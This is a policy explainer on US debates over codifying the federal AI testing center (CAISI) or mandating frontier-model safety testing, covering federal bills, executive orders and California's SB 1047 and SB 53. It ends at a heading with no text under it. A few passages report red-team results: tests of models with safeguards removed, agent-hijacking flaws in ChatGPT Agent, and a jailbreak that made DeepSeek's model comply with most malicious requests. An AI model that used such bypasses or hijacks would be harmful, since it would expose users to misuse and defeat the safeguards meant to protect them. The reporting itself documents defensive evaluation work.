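# Should AI safety advocates push to codify voluntary testing institutes or press for binding mandates?

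## What is the choice between codifying a testing institute and mandating tests?

Since 2023, AI safety advocates have asked US lawmakers for two main things. The first is for Congress to write the federal government's AI testing institute into law. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but only when a model's developer agrees. The second is for Congress or a state legislature to require developers to test their models, publish their safety plans, report accidents or let in outside auditors. Many organizations have asked for both, but they disagree about which to pursue first and what they would give up to get it.

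Both requests concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) from 2023 until June 2025, when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### How voluntary testing works

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate industry. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

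Under an agreement, the developer gives government evaluators access to a model before its public release. Companies often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

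The results go to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses if it chooses, and to officials who want to know what the model can do. The public may see none of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency. CAISI did publish some findings, including research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter that appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued to two White House officials that open findings help future researchers and warn businesses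 away from unsafe Chinese products.

CAISI can do nothing if a developer refuses to take part, or takes part and ignores the results. According to Transformer, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it. But some of that weakness comes from a lack of money and standing rather than from the voluntary design. Britain's equivalent institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found.

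The US government has other ways to stop a model. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend the export of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the company disabled access to them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's evaluations influenced the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president settled the matter among themselves. The power they used lay outside the institute, and no AI safety statute set the terms for its use.

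### An institute without a statute

The executive branch set up the AISI without an act of Congress. In November 2023, at President Biden's direction, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would establish the institute through NIST to support the work assigned to the department by an executive order that same week. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department promised testing, standards and cooperation with similar bodies abroad.

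An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. President Trump withdrew Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute continued to exist, but no statute required the department to keep it or preserve its mission. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* called the institute's status temporary and urged Congress to authorize it permanently. The department continued the staff's testing work, renamed the institute a center, dropping "safety" from the name, and made it industry's main point of contact in government.

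Events in 2026 showed how much an administration can interfere with such a body without abolishing it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the newest testing agreements. The halt to publication followed in June.

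That month the president also set up a second testing scheme through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while NIST is only consulted. The NSA's director decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. A developer may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a compulsory licensing or approval system.

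The administration finalized the tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of what the government would measure or how it would report results. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A scheme created by executive decision can start quickly, but officials can keep its terms secret.

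### What each law would change for a developer

Codifying an institute gives an existing body a basis in statute, so that it no longer depends on executive decision alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in June, is a recent example. Under the bill, developers could still decline to sign a testing agreement without penalty, and the director of the center it would codify would have no power to make or enforce rules.

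Under this text, the center could not make public what a participating developer told it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Even if the center learned that a model was dangerous, regulators could not act on the information the developer had supplied.

The bill would establish the center in law, let it hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than ordinary federal rules allow, and authorize $20 million a year for it, compared with the roughly $15 million it has in 2026. Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a leading advocate of codification, told a hearing that it is "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, MeriTalk reported. The bill only partly addresses that concern. Its provisions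 expire after five years, the Commerce Department would choose the director, whose tenure the bill does not protect, and publishing evaluations would remain optional. Had the bill been law, it would have made abolishing the center much harder, but it probably would not have prevented any of the interventions of April, May and June 2026.

A mandate is a legal duty on developers, backed by penalties, to test, disclose, report or undergo an audit. On the day after it took effect, a company above the law's threshold would have to comply whether or not it thought the exercise worthwhile. How much that changes depends on the duty:

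- **Disclosure** leaves the testing with the developer and makes it show its plans. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes such a duty in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Obernolte. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and then comply with it. California's SB 53, a state law of 2025, already imposes a similar duty.
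- **Audit** brings in an outsider. The same draft would subject large developers to checks by private verifiers that CAISI licenses, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. A developer would need an auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.
- **Government testing** takes the choice of tester away from the company. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit models to the Department of Energy before release or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
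- **A power to block** gives officials the last word. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day.

The table arranges these steps by how much choice the developer loses.

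| Step | Position of the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by executive decision | May offer a model; a president can end the scheme | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
| Voluntary testing in statute | May offer a model; the institute has a legal basis | AI Security and Innovation Act (House bill, 2026) |
| Compulsory disclosure | Must publish a safety framework and follow it | Great American AI Act (discussion draft, 2026) |
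| Compulsory audit | Must submit to checks by a licensed verifier | Great American AI Act, provisions on independent verification |
| Compulsory government testing | Must submit a model to the government before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) |
| Power to block release | Must withhold or restrict a model on the government's order | FRONTIER Act (House bill, 2026) |

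A single bill can combine several of these options. The Great American AI Act draft would codify CAISI, compel disclosure and require audits, with CAISI licensing the auditors. Such a mandate needs a competent institute to run it, which is one reason codification and mandates do not inherently conflict.

The kind of check can also vary separately from whether the law requires it. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. No mandate requires these audits, so they have the same gap that the Congressional Research Service identified in Executive Order 14409's voluntary testing, which is that coverage fails if a major developer declines to take part.

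### Floors, ceilings and the states

Much of the bargaining over these bills concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject.

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety plan and pass a yearly audit, and Congress then requires only the plan. Developers in that state must still pass the audit if the federal law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling, in which case the federal safety law leaves them with fewer obligations than before.

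The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported, and the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the breadth of the draft's clause put off most Democrats and all but ended its chances in the current Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act has no preemption clause, but its limit on the use of developers' information binds state regulators.

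### Why the order matters

The order of the two campaigns matters because advocacy groups have few staff, Congress does not pass AI laws every year, and only a few legislators write these bills. The same six House members released the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, as the list in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) shows. When their offices work on the institute's budget, they have less time for audits.

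Chances to pass legislation are also scarce. As of early 2026, another of Obernolte's bills, which would codify a shared national resource for AI research, had been in committee since the previous March, despite his optimism about it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that change tends to come in short bursts between long lulls. He expects that a frightening incident, or harm to people, could suddenly create interest in strengthening CAISI. If he is right, the outcome depends heavily on which bill is ready at that moment and on how long legislators consider the subject closed afterward.

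Advocates have not split into separate camps over this choice. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organization, asked Congress to authorize the institute and also sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also wanted the institute authorized, but Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Codification looked like the easier request because it could draw on support from companies that opposed mandates. Advocates have to concede more for it when it is part of a larger package, as in the Great American AI Act draft, which combines the statute for CAISI with duties that advocates want and a limit on state law that many of them do not want.

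## What came of the push to write the federal AI institute into law?

Committees in two consecutive Congresses approved bills to codify the institute, first in 2024 and again in 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. The institute has continued to operate under executive authority alone, and its experience since 2024 shows what such a body can keep or lose without a statute.

### The campaign of 2024

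The campaign began on April 23, 2024, when more than 80 organizations wrote to the members of Congress who set agency budgets and asked them to fully fund NIST's request for AI work. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of five organizers, put the request at $48 million for the agency's research account, some of it intended for the new institute. The organizers also complained that Congress had just cut NIST's budget. They did not get the increase. Congress never passed a regular budget for fiscal 2025, and in March 2025 it extended the previous year's spending, with some changes, until September.

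On July 29, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent Congress a letter asking it to write the institute into law. ARI, an advocacy group that had also helped organize the April letter, sponsored this one with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. More than 45 organizations signed it, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee was due to take up a bill on the institute a few days later.

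The case in the July letter was mostly commercial. Many businesses hesitated to adopt AI because they could not judge its risks, and the institute could bring experts together to write voluntary standards that would reassure those businesses. The signatories saw NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. They did not mention catastrophe, although two of them, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work largely to prevent one.

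By October both chambers had a bill out of committee. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, by voice vote (MeriTalk reported), which leaves no record of how each member voted. The House Science Committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. On October 21 more than 60 organizations wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, asking them to merge the two bills and pass the result before the end of the year. In the letter, which the software trade association SIIA (2024) signed and posted, they asked for an institute that would test AI systems before release and warned that other countries, which were setting up their own institutes, might otherwise write the rules.

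The list of supporters had changed since the spring. OpenAI signed all three letters, while Anthropic and Google joined only in October, along with Lockheed Martin, Samsung and several more trade associations. The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, signed the April letter but neither of the later ones. The coalition for a statute therefore leaned more toward industry than the coalition for funding had. That does not prove that the groups missing from the later letters objected to a statute, and the April letter concerned a budget that many groups could support for their own reasons.

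### Why Congress did not finish the job

Neither chamber held a floor vote on its bill, so no roll call shows who stopped codification. The best evidence of the objections comes from Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, attached to the Senate bill an amendment against federal policies that would require AI systems to be designed to prevent unequal effects on protected groups. He and other Republicans suspected that officials would use "safety" as a cover for political control of AI output. In its 2024 platform, the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. The institute's main job was to carry out parts of that order.

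After the November election these objections carried more weight. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and Cruz was about to become the committee's chairman. Republicans who disliked the institute in its existing form had little reason to write it into law in December when their party could rewrite or drop it in January. Sponsors of small bills often attach them to large ones that must pass, but Congress passed the annual defense bill and the year-end spending bill without a provision for the institute. The two codification bills lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

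Opposition to AI safety work was probably only part of the cause. The two committees had approved different texts, and the weeks after an election leave little time to reconcile them. The long list of corporate signatories shows that many companies would accept a statute, but not how much any of them would lobby for one.

### The institute on its own

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In March NIST sent new terms to its outside research partners, removing "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June, he also told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. These changes redirected the institute within six months of the inauguration,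 and none required a vote in Congress.

CAISI's technical work continued, and some of it was good. In 2025 its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That September CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's and American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

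These results make the center's later lack of public findings harder to interpret. The safety documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 models don't credit it with finding any vulnerabilities. Its testing may have become weaker, or its findings may have stayed in classified channels. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders have had little way to tell which explanation is right.

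The center's leadership became less stable in 2026. Chris Fall took over after the White House removed Collin Burns in April, then resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

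Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the center had been informally told to report to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be right, since advisers close to the president often have less freedom to publish.

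The center has also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Both bills to codify it keep the initials CAISI.

The institute's funding has hardly changed. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported, the same ceiling it had set in fiscal 2024. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News put it at about eight times. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, and they differ mainly over whether the American center has $15 million or $10 million. SIIA claimed a tenfold gap in both money and staff in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Senator Todd Young's office. That looks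 like a round number from an organization arguing for more funds, and Transformer put the difference in staff at just over threefold.

Few people in Washington have defended the center's budget as adequate. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* noted that Kratsios has told lawmakers CAISI would benefit from more resources. Obernolte put its needs at close to $100 million a year, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. The title of an October commentary, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), states a common complaint among people who have worked on the problem.

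### The bills of 2026

Cantwell and Young adapted their bill to the new administration and reintroduced it on February 26, 2026, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) described the new version as reflecting both President Trump's AI plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The long title of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) includes the aim of helping AI companies of all sizes to "succeed and thrive".

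CAISI is one part of a broad research bill. The center would write voluntary standards with companies and develop benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems. NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would set up testbeds, which are shared facilities where companies could examine what their systems can do. The bill would also create prize competitions and an alliance with friendly countries on standards, and require science agencies to release at least 20 datasets. According to MeriTalk, it would require NIST to develop red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and would call for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. Entities controlled by foreign adversaries could not use NIST's resources.

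ARI supported this version too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, urged Congress to pass it and then follow with legislation on AI's full impact on workers and families. He was in effect asking Congress to codify the institute first and pass stricter laws later.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is narrower and more concerned with security. He introduced it on June 18 with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, the chairman of the House Science Committee. The text that the House released before the committee's vote would have the center examine specific attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, extracting a copy of it or jailbreaking it. The center would also evaluate foreign models and compare their abilities with those of American ones. Within 180 days it would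 have to define which systems count as "frontier", and so which ones the voluntary agreements should cover.

The committee took up the bill on June 25 and approved it unanimously. It also adopted one change with some bearing on catastrophic risk. According to the House Science Committee, an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directed the center to track autonomous AI research and development, meaning AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help.

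Funding was harder to settle, though nobody at the meeting seems to have argued for less. Obernolte called his own bill's figure of $20 million a year "insufficient." He offered and then withdrew amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap of 15 on specially paid experts. Roll Call reported that he said the right number was not yet clear in either case.

Babin made a similar argument in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, saying that funding should perhaps go even higher than the amendments proposed, but that the committee should not endanger the bill's later progress. The committee therefore voted unanimously without settling how much funding the center should get. The vote shows that both parties on the committee wanted the center, but it is weak evidence of how much the full House would spend on it.

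| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations, with testbeds at national laboratories | Security evaluations of American and foreign frontier systems, with voluntary standards |
| Developers' part | Voluntary | Voluntary, by agreement with the center |
| Money for the center | No sum in the sponsors' summary | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
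| Hiring | Wider authority to hire AI experts, with audits of temporary fellows | Up to 15 experts on special pay |
| Last recorded step | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee | House Science Committee approval, June 25, 2026 |

AIP's tracker of science legislation, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's vote as the last action on the House bill. PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows no step for the Senate bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee. Obernolte also included codification in the draft Great American AI Act, which ties it to limits on state law.

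Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take the majority that month. Chamber of Progress, a tech policy coalition, is already asking the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The new majority may be friendlier to safety legislation in general, but it may also prefer stronger bills to one its members wrote to win Republican support.

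### What a statute would have protected

If Congress had passed a codification bill in December 2024, the institute would have had a firmer legal basis. It survived the next two years without a statute because the Trump administration chose to rename it and keep it. A statute would have mattered most if the administration had wanted to close it.

Even if the institute had been written into law, its protection would have been incomplete. Congress established the US Agency for International Development as an agency in a 1998 law, but the administration ended its operations by July 2025 and moved what remained to the State Department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, fared better for a time. Its acting head told the staff to stop nearly all work in February 2025, and the employees' union and several other groups sued. In March a federal judge ordered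 the administration to keep the bureau running while the case continued, ruling that only Congress could abolish it.

A statute thus gives opponents of a closure grounds to sue, but someone with standing has to bring the case. The consumer bureau has a large unionized staff and handles complaints from the public, while CAISI has a small staff and deals mainly with companies that take part voluntarily. Those companies might not want to sue the government that buys their products and controls their exports.

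A statute would have done less for the budget. Congress would still have had to approve the money each year, as it already does for CAISI without an authorization. A higher authorized figure would give CAISI's supporters an argument in the yearly budget negotiations, but budget writers could come to treat a low one as normal. The House text authorizes money through fiscal 2032, although the center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, that basis would expire about nine months before the end of fiscal 2032.

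An agency can continue to exist and keep its legal duties but lose the staff it needs to perform them. Congress requires the National Center for Education Statistics to collect and publish data on American schools, but in early 2025 the administration canceled many of the center's contracts and cut its staff from about 100 people to a handful. CAISI is smaller and depends on specialists whom AI companies would gladly hire, so it could lose its ability to do its work even faster.

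Codification would have protected the mission more, depending on the wording. Under the House bill the director "shall" evaluate frontier systems, so an administration that stopped all such work would break the law. But the list of duties is long, and the text does not say how many models the center must test or how thoroughly. An administration could comply while spending most of the budget on Chinese models. It could also set up a rival scheme elsewhere, as the president did with his executive order of June 2026.

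The center would have to publish its standards and guidelines, but not its evaluations. The Commerce secretary would also have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on new AI abilities that could affect national security. If this requirement had been in force in 2026, Congress would have received regular reports on the center's work even after the public assessments stopped. Those reports would still have come from the secretary, whose department runs the center.

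A statute would probably have done least for the center's independence. The House bill places the center inside NIST, which would make a formal transfer to the White House legally doubtful, but officials could still ask the staff to report there informally. The three-month deadline for appointing a director covers only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access would be useful while the director had the administration's confidence, but the director could be dismissed the same day that confidence was lost.

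Even a fixed term offers limited protection. The commissioner of labor statistics serves a four-year term by law, but in August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post, as the law allowed, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau had a long-established monthly release schedule and kept publishing the figures after she left. A legal duty to publish evaluations on a set timetable might therefore be worth more to CAISI than a protected director, but the House bill contains no such duty.

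### Britain's larger institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It began as a task force with £100 million and became a permanent part of the department responsible for technology. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and its budget has since reached about £66 million a year. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but they did not cut its budget.

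Labour came to office promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers said they would also write the institute into law. They had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, and in mid-2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers. Its growth is good evidence that a testing body with money, skilled staff and political support can become capable without being written into law.

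American advocates cannot easily copy the arrangement. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get its spending plans through Parliament, so a minister who promises several years of funding can normally deliver it. An American president must get the money from Congress each year, and the leaders of the Commerce Department can change with each election. The British institute is still vulnerable, because a future government could close it without repealing a law.

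## What came of the campaigns for binding AI safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding AI safety laws since 2025, while Congress has passed neither a mandate nor a statute for the testing institute. Supporters of the state laws gave up much of what they had first asked for to get them passed. California's SB 1047, the bill that began the campaign, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The laws that passed mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

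### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California is a formal role that gives them a place in the negotiations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice wanted safeguards against AI disasters. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and the bill included a plan for one.

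The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. The final text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

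From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish the report with sensitive parts removed. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model.

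The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

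SB 1047 also relied on the federal institute. A new state board would have approved rules for auditors and guidance for developers, and both had to be consistent with the AISI's guidance. The two sponsors that were also lobbying Congress for the institute therefore had a practical reason to want both laws. The bill would have tied California's rules to a body that the Trump administration renamed and redirected in 2025.

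### The fight over the bill

Wiener amended the bill many times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five new versions between June 5 and August 22 alone. According to Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), critics complained that the bill was vague about when a model had caused a disaster, and its sponsors then excluded cases in which the model merely repeated information available elsewhere. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and accepted a duty of "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, in place of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic, which had hesitated over an earlier version, supported the bill after Wiener made changes it wanted.

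The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). After a summer of campaigning against it, the bill passed its final votes in late August, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

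Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represents San Francisco. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, Californians favored it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll that people on both sides had helped to word.

Much of the argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown requirement would destroy the open-source AI community, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people run. The final text applied the requirement only to copies under the developer's control. But companies that release open models still had reason to worry, because their duty of care extended to versions that outsiders had cheaply modified.

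Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, objected that SB 1047's requirements were too vague and that a state government lacked the resources to enforce such a technical law. They also thought that one state's view of the risks might not represent the country's. Salib, who is skeptical of most AI regulation, replied that nearly every law contains vague terms and nearly every regulator is short of resources. He thought critics should have opposed the bill only if they could describe a better one and expect Congress to pass it. His reply answers the complaint about vagueness well, but the complaint about state resources has been harder to dismiss, and it came up again when Illinois passed its audit requirement.

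Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out a California law. But he wanted one based on evidence, and he cited the AISI's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach.

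Astral Codex Ten called these reasons a pretext, noting that nobody in the debate had been asking for stricter rules on small models. It speculated that Newsom wanted to please wealthy technology donors, but had no direct evidence. The bill he signed a year later is a better test of his reasons.

### The commission and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop AI safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

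In its final report of June 2025, the group favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and hidden the evidence. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge with officials and outside experts.

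Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called it much narrower than its predecessor. A developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of its models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get legal protection when they report serious dangers.

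SB 53 contains no general duty to make a model safe. A developer can comply by publishing a plan with weak safeguards and following it. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025 to meet industry objections. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

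SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 did in one respect, because it lets the attorney general seek a fine when a developer fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed. The sponsors also kept the provisions on internal use, which matter because companies often run their strongest models privately before releasing them. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that industry wanted those provisions removed and that advocates had to negotiate hard to keep them.

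Anthropic supported the bill, and several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 did not answer the main objection in Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it does even less to regulate small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this objection to SB 53, citing a warning in the commission's report about thresholds based on company size. Newsom signed it anyway, so the scope of SB 1047 probably mattered less to him than how demanding its duties were, or than the lack of an expert report he could point to.

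### New York and Illinois

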